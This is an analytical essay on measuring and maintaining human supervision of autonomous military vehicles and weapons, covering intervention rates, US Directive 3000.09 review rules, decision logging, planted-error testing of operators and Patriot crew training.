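Replacing an onboard driver with a remote assistant can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a car makes 100 errors and an onboard driver corrects 80, leaving 20. With a remote assistant instead, the car detects a problem and signals for help in 60 cases, and the assistant resolves 90% of those, or 54. That leaves 46 errors uncorrected, including 40 for which the car never signalled for help.

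In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that depend less on a driver's judgement, such as system failures, immobilised driverless cars, traffic violations and sudden braking. Braking would count if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Sensors can record such braking whether or not anyone is in the car.

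Interventions can also fall because the person driving improves. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 183 disengagements involving trainees who drove cars remotely while a safety driver sat inside. Safety drivers stepped in significantly less often as trainees gained experience, within the first 400 kilometres. Hans works for Vay, a remote-driving company, but the result is plausible. A military unit whose remote drivers change every year or two could see its intervention rate jump after each change and then fall again, even if it kept the same vehicles.

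### Where the civilian comparison breaks down

The same problems of definition apply to military vehicles. An army that changes vehicles, safety instructions or reporting rules between a trial and service can expect its recorded intervention rate to jump or fall, as rates did in California. It can also expect takeovers to disappear from its records when the safety driver leaves, unless it counts remote help separately.

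California's rates don't apply directly to military vehicles. Civilian robot cars drive on mapped roads with lanes and traffic rules, and companies can test them on the same streets for millions of miles. RACER was built for ground that nobody had mapped for it. To show with 95% confidence that it needed help no more often than Waymo's cars did in 2020, its testers would have to drive about 90,000 miles without an intervention, or roughly 370 experiments the size of the one in the Mojave. DARPA says its engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. That is valuable in war, but each retraining weakens the case for combining the miles driven before and after it.

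An enemy also changes which errors matter, because it may study a vehicle's weaknesses in order to trap it, unlike other drivers in California, who generally don't. An opponent who learned that a robot brakes when it mistakes harmless ground for a ditch could dig shallow trenches to hold it in a field of fire.

When a civilian car needs help, stopping is usually safe enough, although it may block traffic. But a supply truck that stops during an ambush becomes an easier target and can trap the trucks behind it.

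Remote assistance also requires a working communications link. The 11th Armored Cavalry's robots were meant to scout 12 to 15 kilometres into enemy territory, where nobody could follow in a chase vehicle. If jamming blocked half the requests for help in the earlier example, the vehicle's log would contain fewer interventions. Assistants would resolve 27 errors instead of 54, and in 30 more cases the vehicle would wait for an answer that never came.

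## Review under Directive 3000.09 before development and fielding

Directive 3000.09 governs the design, testing, fielding and use of machines that can use force. It covers only weapons, so a self-driving supply truck needs no approval under it. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires a *senior review* for some autonomous weapons, in which top defence officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

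### Classifying the weapon

A programme first has to establish whether its weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, which depends on who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

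A semi-autonomous weapon's software can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to impact. A strike drone that flies the last few hundred metres without a radio link, like those used in Ukraine, would probably count as semi-autonomous because the pilot has already selected its target.

A specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target, or a type such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. It is less clear what happens when a group changes after an operator selects it. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be 10 kilometres away in any direction. The swarm might have to search more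 than 300 square kilometres, and a tank it found might never have belonged to the formation.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and systems that aren't weapons. It therefore probably doesn't cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to attack with separate weapons. According to CSIS, treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

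### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are time-critical or could overwhelm the defences
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
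- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

All but the semi-autonomous weapons may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The distinction is not clear-cut, because enemy tanks usually have people inside, as Breaking Defense points out, and so do many aircraft.

Breaking Defense cites Patriot and Aegis as defences whose automatic modes fit the exemption. Some of the best-documented failures of supervision therefore involve a class of weapon exempt from senior review. The need to respond quickly to an attack justifies an automatic mode, but it is a weaker reason to skip a review that would take place months or years earlier.

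The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The operator of a defensive weapon may now supervise it over a network from another site. If the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire, according to Breaking Defense. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the publication that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory.

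Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. The Pentagon's acquisition chief must also ensure that its rules require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

### Two approvals, with testing in between

If a weapon isn't exempt, three officials must approve it at each stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
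|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The service has demonstrated that the weapon, interface, procedures and training allow it |
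| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Monitoring in service | Not on the list | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A working group advises these officials. It includes representatives from the Pentagon's legal, AI and operational test offices, but neither stage requires the test director's approval.

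For major programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, says the directive doesn't cover the laboratory work and field experiments that come earlier. A prototype could therefore spend years in experiments before senior officials consider how people will supervise it, as long as no unit uses it operationally.

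Between the two approvals, the service must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and show that the service can quickly reprogram any AI.

After the initial operational test, the service must check that each change to the weapon has left its critical safety features intact. The test director can order further tests of a new operating state or of the whole weapon. The weapon needs a new senior review before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference.

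Changes in the crew aren't on that list, so a unit could halve its training course or give each operator twice as many drones without that alone requiring a new senior review. Either change might reduce the catch rate more than a software update would.

Retesting can also lag behind the software. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that even small changes in training data can alter how a machine-learning system behaves, and that checking one version may take longer than building the next. If a full retest takes six weeks and programmers finish a new version every two weeks, the tested version will be three versions behind by the time a unit can use it. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review continues throughout development. This could catch design faults earlier, but it can't show how a crew will behave after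 months of using the finished weapon.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, legal review and operator training, which are in other parts of the directive, should still apply. However, the senior officials would no longer have to verify that the service had met them.

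### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, including the exempt ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though many people think it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and think tanks often cite this nonexistent requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* likewise points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

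The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target may therefore exercise enough judgment even if nobody sees the individual target before the weapon strikes.

The US government has defended this flexibility since at least 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. An air defence crew facing a ballistic missile has less time to deliberate than a drone pilot watching a parked truck. But because the directive sets no threshold, a reviewer can't cite its text to reject a weapon just because its operators catch only 20% of its errors.

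### A defensive interceptor

The Air Force might want interceptor drones to protect an air base from mass drone attacks. In this hypothetical design, an operator activates a defended zone, software selects targets inside it, and a stop button calls off any interceptor. The weapon is autonomous because software selects the targets. But it is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it and it defends a staffed base against attacks that could overwhelm the defences, so the Air Force can document the exemption and proceed.

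In the operational test, the software chooses the wrong target in six of 300 engagements, and the operators stop five of the six. Testers could reasonably report that the weapon allows human judgment. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors operators stop runs from about 36% to almost 100%. The directive doesn't require the Air Force to insert more errors into the test to narrow that range.

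The exemption also depends on how the Air Force uses the weapon. If a commander sent the interceptors 50 kilometres forward to hunt drones over enemy territory, they would no longer provide local defence of the base. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region, must ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

### An offensive loitering munition

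A *loitering munition* is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Army might want one that can attack tanks beyond the reach of its radio link. Whether it needs senior review depends on what the operator selects.

| What the operator selects | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| One tank, seen on video | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A particular formation that scouts have found | Semi-autonomous | No |
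| Any tank of one model within 100 square kilometres | Autonomous | Yes |

If the Army intends to use all three modes, the whole weapon needs approval. The directive's wording is less clear if the munition can search alone but the Army plans to use it only against targets an operator has selected, as Anduril says of its Altius drone. Such a weapon fits the definition of autonomous because it "can" select targets, but also that of semi-autonomous because it is "intended" to attack only the operator's targets. The directive's flow chart supports going by intention, since it exempts a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

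Before developing the search mode, the Army would have to show the three officials that the design keeps each attack within a set area and time, such as 100 square kilometres and 40 minutes. A munition that can't finish its attack within those limits must end it or get further instructions from an operator. With no radio link, it can only end the attack. Testers might then try the munition against decoys, farm machinery and jamming before the Army sought approval to field it. If the Army later retrained it to hunt rocket launchers, the new target set would probably require another senior review.

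Nobody could override the munition's choice of target once it was out of radio range. The directive allows this if the officials consider the commander's choice of area, time and target type an appropriate level of judgment. Reviewers would have no override rate, so they would have to rely on how often the software errs and how well commanders choose the area.

### Training, stop controls and override rates

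Each service must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review its training, tactics and doctrine. The training for Patriot's Build 6 test showed that completing a course doesn't prove that operators perform well.

The interface must be understandable to a trained operator and show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status. Such feedback would have helped the watch team on USS Gettysburg, who didn't know their IFF was faulty. Operators also need clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off.

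An operator may be able to turn off a function without being able to stop an attack that has already started. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but don't specify that this must be possible throughout an attack.

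The directive doesn't require anyone to measure an override rate, in trials or in service. The research and engineering chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but these apply to the autonomy's performance, not the operator's. The test director sets standards for collecting data after fielding and could include overrides, but doesn't have to.

The best textual basis for tracking overrides is the monitoring regime that officials must verify before fielding. It has to identify changes in a weapon's environment, data inputs and "use" that could contribute to failures. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. A crew that gradually stops checking targets arguably fits both descriptions, so a test director would have good grounds to demand override data.

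### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The publication suggested two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. Horowitz later confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, which fits the first explanation better. The exemptions for semi-autonomous and defensive weapons could largely explain the absence of reviews.

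The Pentagon has disclosed less since the 2023 revision. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), spokespeople repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In August 2023, an unnamed senior official said that the department had started the process but that the details were "not unclassified". The official may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group had begun its work.

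Congress now receives more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent laws require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of waivers. None of these three requirements specifically covers how well operators supervise the weapons.

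### A workable procedure or a weak restraint

Supporters value the 2023 revision mainly because it makes clear what programme managers have to do. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version required a review without explaining how to start one. The revision added a flow chart and the working group, which can advise a service on whether its weapon needs review. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the Pentagon's own news service, reports that the core of the policy stayed the same. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light" by showing them which criteria they had to meet.

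The senior review requires extensive evidence, and CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous", but no public record shows how officials conduct the review or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the revised directive inadequate. It objects to the waiver, the undefined standard of judgment and the secrecy about which weapons officials have reviewed. It also criticises the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The distinction matters for overrides because an operator may correctly judge that a target is wrong and still have no means of stopping the attack.

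Human Rights Watch argues that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers force against the wrong target but no longer covers all unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. The full definition does cover some of that harm, because it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch's stronger criticism is that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

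It does credit the revision with requiring limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. Its larger demand is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons that lack meaningful human control, neither of which the directive prohibits. A ban on weapons without meaningful control would rule out the hypothetical munition's search mode if nobody could stop the search. But for a weapon with an operator at a console, inspectors would still need evidence that the operator's control was more than nominal.

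### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement, and Wood and Hamilton still linked to the 2023 text on 23 September. The Pentagon could have issued an update without releasing it, since the memorandum doesn't require publication.

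CSIS describes the annual review as the first fixed revision cycle for the directive, although general Pentagon rules already required the department to update, reissue or cancel it every ten years. An annual review would suit software that changes monthly, but if definitions changed between a weapon's trial and its first years of service, the two periods could be harder to compare.

The memorandum requires the update to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI systems are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. These aims could conflict. The memorandum doesn't mention override rates, but it separately ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days, which could include measuring those rates.

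DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about what he called a "compressed" timetable. Gallego's office (2026) published questions he wanted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to answer by 26 June, including how the revised policy would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on US troops.

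Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would codify the existing review and require a way to intervene in or terminate an operation, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of target selection data and logic. Those records would help reviewers count the decisions operators let stand, but reviewers would still need to find out which were wrong.

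### A smaller test office

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and can order retesting after changes. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its functions were redundant. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds in its fiscal 2027 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association.

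The military services run the tests, so a smaller office doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, but it does leave fewer independent staff to question a test plan with too few machine errors to measure how often operators catch them. The Senate draft would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

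On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memorandum requires approval authorities to treat delays as operational risks. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. This could save time without lowering standards, because one base could reuse evidence that another had gathered.

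Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the new version requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of their counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. It also removes a line that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a fielding review, and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The deletion doesn't show that fielding reviews have ended, and the Pentagon hadn't explained it when the article appeared.

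Drones have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission, so delaying defenses against them is risky. But many weapons that defend bases are already exempt from senior review, which makes the remaining safety and legal checks more important. Under the memorandum, refusing a request triggers a report of risk. Vincent's articles describe no similar report when a reviewer approves a weapon too readily. This difference gives reviewers a reason to refuse less often, even if the weapons are no safer.

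### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum with a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

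Creating the command requires legislation, although the memorandum provides for the defence secretary to delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act. The planners also want the command to have the authority to buy equipment, as a military service does. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, certifying operators and submitting weapons for review. If the command starts buying its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to decide whether the command takes on those duties too.

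The November memorandum also set a 4 December deadline for instructing the services on robotics career fields. A dedicated career field could spare drone units the rapid turnover of Patriot crews.

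## Checking after fielding that operators still catch errors

After fielding, a unit can estimate how often operators catch the machine's errors by reviewing records of real decisions or by planting errors. Records show how operators perform with real targets and real boredom, but estimates based on them are slow to obtain and imprecise. Planting errors produces estimates sooner, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the machine makes.

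### What to log

A useful log has five entries for every machine decision, including those that nobody overrode.

| Entry | Example from an air defence console | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's decision | Software version 6.2 calls track 318 a missile | How many decisions there were, and under which software |
| Time available | 41 seconds until an abort would come too late | Whether anyone could have stopped it |
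| What the operator saw | No IFF reply; altitude page unopened | Whether evidence was missing or unread |
| Action taken | Operator held fire after 18 seconds | How often operators override, and how long they check |
| Later verdict | Flight records show a friendly jet | Who was right |

The log should also note how long the operator had been on watch and how many other tracks or vehicles they were handling.

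The verdict on each decision is the hardest entry to fill in. Reviewers need evidence that the operator lacked, such as flight records, and they shouldn't know what the operator did. They must also be allowed to answer "unknown". If they check 200 decisions that operators let stand, find ten wrong and can't judge 20, the share of errors is between 5% and 15%. Leaving out those 20 would give a single figure of 5.6% and hide the uncertainty.

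With verdicts on all the overrides and on a random sample of the other decisions, a unit can estimate its catch rate:

*h* = justified overrides / (justified overrides + estimated missed errors)

Suppose operators override 200 of 5,000 decisions in a month, and reviewers find that 120 of those overrides were justified. The reviewers then check 400 of the 4,800 decisions that stood and find eight errors, or 2%. At that rate, operators would have missed about 96 errors in all and caught 120 of about 216, a catch rate of 56%. Because this estimate depends on only eight observed errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 74%, and a serious decline could go unnoticed for months.

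The log can also show earlier, weaker signs of trouble. If operators who used to open the altitude page before most decisions now rarely do, somebody should ask why. But people get faster with practice, so a shorter check isn't necessarily worse.

Operators may resent a log that supervisors use mainly to assign blame. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend following the example of air traffic control centres and nuclear submarine crews, who treat near misses as symptoms of a fault in the system. An air defence unit could treat every justified override the same way by asking why the machine was wrong and how the operator noticed.

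### False threats at airports

Real bombs in baggage are so rare that no airport could judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had planted the image. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff search the bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, a message also appears when a screener misses a planted image.

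*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest published check of whether these scores reflect how well screeners catch real prohibited items. The study analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of those items, and a planted-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

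Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so scores on planted images are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners thought about a third of one airport's planted images looked unrealistic.

Trends in the scores are also hard to interpret. The average rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. A weapon crew's score could similarly stay steady while its checking became less careful, if the crew was also growing familiar with the planted errors.

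Planting errors may also change the behaviour it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained one and gave feedback on them. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

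In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A crew that regularly sees planted cases of friendly jets labelled as missiles may get better at catching that mistake without improving at others. The experiment used letters on a screen, which are very different from radar tracks, but the result is a good reason to plant several kinds of error and to keep some kinds out of training altogether.

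Test results can also depend on who runs the tests. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that some airports had failed to report screeners' test results and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, wasn't systematically looking for national trends. Tests by an independent contractor also indicated that the TSA's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. Defense Daily reports that a later GAO review found that the TSA's inspections office produced good covert-test data, while the office responsible for screening operations couldn't ensure the quality of its own. An armed force would have similar reasons not to let the unit being tested run these tests.

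### How many errors to plant

Suppose a crew caught 80% of errors in its operational test, and its commander wants to know if the rate has since dropped to 50%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of planted errors needed at each stage:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₂ is 0.5 and *p̄* is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. The numerator is about 3.46 and the denominator is 0.09, so *n* rounds up to 39. On average, operators would catch about 31 of the 39 errors at the first stage and 19 or 20 at the second.

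| Change in catch rate | Planted errors needed at each stage |
|---|---|
| 80% to 20% | 10 |
| 80% to 50% | 39 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |

A few dozen planted errors can thus reveal a collapse in supervision but not a gradual decline. The errors shouldn't be too easy, because when operators catch nearly all of them, it takes hundreds to detect a change (last row). Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

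The calculation assumes the 39 results are independent, but one operator's results tend to be alike. If each operator faces *m* planted errors and the correlation between an operator's results is *ρ*, the total number of planted errors must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.2, a unit would need about 55 errors if each operator faced three, and about 133 if each faced 13. The unit should therefore spread the errors across as many operators as it can.

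Thirty-nine errors can show that a unit has declined, but they are too few to judge one person. At the European airport, each screener had to view about 100 images for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year.

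Testers should also plant correct decisions that look odd, because an operator who blocked everything would catch every planted error. The researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from the airport data, because many of the rejected bags the software counted had broken rules on liquids or laptops.

Waiting for real errors would take far longer than planting them. A battery that sees 48 decisions a day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 would need more than two years to encounter 39 errors. With one planted error in each of three daily shifts, it would need 13 days.

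### Simulators first, live consoles with care

The Army already has outside testers who could do this for Patriot. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a team from a higher headquarters that certifies crews before they deploy. The team runs three or four simulated air battles a day, of 20 to 45 minutes each, and adds novel but plausible situations, sometimes at short notice. If three crews took part in each battle and each faced one misclassified track, the team would observe 39 such cases in about four days. Repeating the exercise halfway through the deployment would give a before-and-after comparison.

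Crews know when they are in a simulator, so their score there is probably the best they can do. Planting errors during an ordinary watch would be a fairer test, but it is much more dangerous than doing so at an airport, where a false alarm leads only to a bag search. If the system were in automatic mode and the crew failed to stop it from engaging a planted track, it could fire a real missile at a target that doesn't exist and hit a friendly jet, as Hawley believes Patriot did in 2003.

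A planted track could also spread over the data link, and a neighbouring battery could mistake it for a real threat. A crew that had grown used to tests might dismiss a real missile as another test.

A safer arrangement is a second console that receives the live radar picture plus planted errors but has no physical connection to the launchers or the outgoing data link. An off-duty crew could work a normal watch there. Knowing that they can't fire may make them less careful, but they would face the usual traffic and tedium.

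When software proposes ground targets for approval, there is more time and room for an extra safeguard. Testers could add false targets to the review queue, each with a hidden tag that makes the next system refuse it. They would have to test that refusal thoroughly, because if a tag failed, a strike could hit the wrong place.

### Training for a machine that is sometimes wrong

Hawley and colleagues wanted Patriot crews to adjust their trust in the system to the situation. To do that, crews need to know how reliable the system is, why it fails and which conditions make failure more likely. That depends on tests that push the system to its limits, and on developers who are "brutally honest" with crews about the results. The researchers cite evidence that people can manage imperfect automation if they are warned about the nature and source of its faults. But the researchers weren't sure that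 even well-prepared crews could apply such knowledge in combat.

They wanted training to include surprise events and closely coached practice. They also wanted crews to train together and instructors to judge them on the whole air battle. A trainee can pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the battle.

Exposing operators to failures takes few resources, and it is consistent with the laboratory finding that people watch automation more closely when its reliability varies. But Hawley and colleagues warn that operators soon treat a fault included in the syllabus as another drill, and Becker's students improved mainly at finding targets like the planted ones.

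Time was the researchers' other concern. They compared how long people took to qualify for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

Israeli operators also had to take periodic hands-on exams after qualifying, and those who failed came off alert duty automatically. If the exam includes machine errors, it comes close to measuring how often operators catch them after fielding. The comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews caught more errors, and Hawley and colleagues don't claim that 31 months is the right length.

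The US Army adopted the parts of this advice that were easiest to add, and the certification team's surprises are close to what Hawley and colleagues wanted. Coached practice didn't spread beyond the demonstration with one unit, and Hawley, writing in Armed Forces Journal, blamed bureaucratic resistance. Graves and colleagues later found junior soldiers at the controls, including a private (the second-lowest enlisted rank) who routinely filled the assistant's seat in the engagement station.

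Graves and colleagues developed a desktop trainer to teach new crew members how experts think through ambiguous situations. Soldiers who tried it reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas, but their own ratings are weak evidence that they would catch more errors.

Recent changes to Patriot jobs could help or hurt operators' ability to catch errors. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) reports that the Army will merge the jobs of Patriot operator and launcher crew member, but according to Task & Purpose, the Army is keeping both jobs and adding a third that combines them. Either way, soldiers in the combined job will have more to learn. Maintenance already took up more than half of the operators' initial course when Hawley and colleagues examined it.

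Patriot units also have little time to train. TWZ reports that in July 2025 a senior Army officer said only 14 of the 15 Patriot battalions were available and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. A certificate from before such a deployment is poor evidence of how a crew performs at the end of it.

### Changing the job or the machine

Handing tasks back to operators from time to time might keep them alert and skilled. Hawley notes that people who only supervise a machine gradually lose the ability to do its work, and are slower to notice trouble and step back in. The evidence for handing tasks back is still mostly indirect, and Hawley and colleagues left open whether Patriot crews should first learn the job with less automation. Crews could practise in semi-automatic mode during quiet periods or in a simulator, but not against real ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast.

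Adding decision points, such as Patriot's Weapon Safe consent step, gives operators more chances to step in. The consent step does little to help an operator who believes a false display, and its effect on how often operators catch errors is unpublished. Asking for a specific fact, such as whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, would probably be more useful because the operator has to look at the evidence to answer.

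To limit the number of drones per operator, a unit could plant errors while an operator supervises three drones, then six, then twelve, and choose the largest number at which the catch rate is still acceptable. Such a limit gives operators more time to check each drone, which more training can't do. However, the unit would need more operators, and it would have to repeat the test if the drones began to make decisions faster.

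Software updates can change both the machine's errors and the operator's ability to spot them. Directive 3000.09 requires checks on critical safety features after changes, but a good retest would also include the crew. Engineers could replay a month of recorded sensor data through the old and new versions and list every decision that changed. Testers could then plant the new version's typical mistakes in the crew's retest, since crews may have learned to catch only the old version's mistakes.

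### What closer supervision costs

Crews who doubt the machine more will also block more of its correct decisions. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and new training raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% but also raises the false override rate from 2% to 5%. Operators will catch six more errors and wrongly block about 29 more correct decisions. The training does more good than harm if the errors would kill allied pilots and a second interceptor can still stop each missile, but not if every blocked shot lets a missile reach a city.

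The case for automation is even stronger in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but says such attacks clearly require a high level of automation. Operators who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed and restrict it too much.

One compromise is to require an operator's consent to fire unless more than a set number of missiles are inbound. This rule would have required consent during most of Patriot's 2003 campaign. But an enemy who learned the threshold could use decoys to exceed it, and false tracks might exceed it by accident.

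### Why not set a target override rate?

A simpler standard, such as requiring operators to override 10% of decisions, would not prove that they are paying attention. An operator could meet it by rejecting every tenth decision without looking, and would catch only 10% of the errors.

A target override rate would also penalise improvements in the machine. In the earlier example of a better machine, watchful operators overrode 6.5% of its decisions. To reach 10% without catching any more errors, they would have to block another 35 correct decisions in every 1,000, which in missile defence would include some shots at real missiles.

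Setting a maximum override rate is no better. With a limit of 7%, the less watchful operators in that example would pass at 6.5% despite letting through 80 errors per 1,000 decisions, while the trial crew, which let through only 20, would fail at 12.5%.

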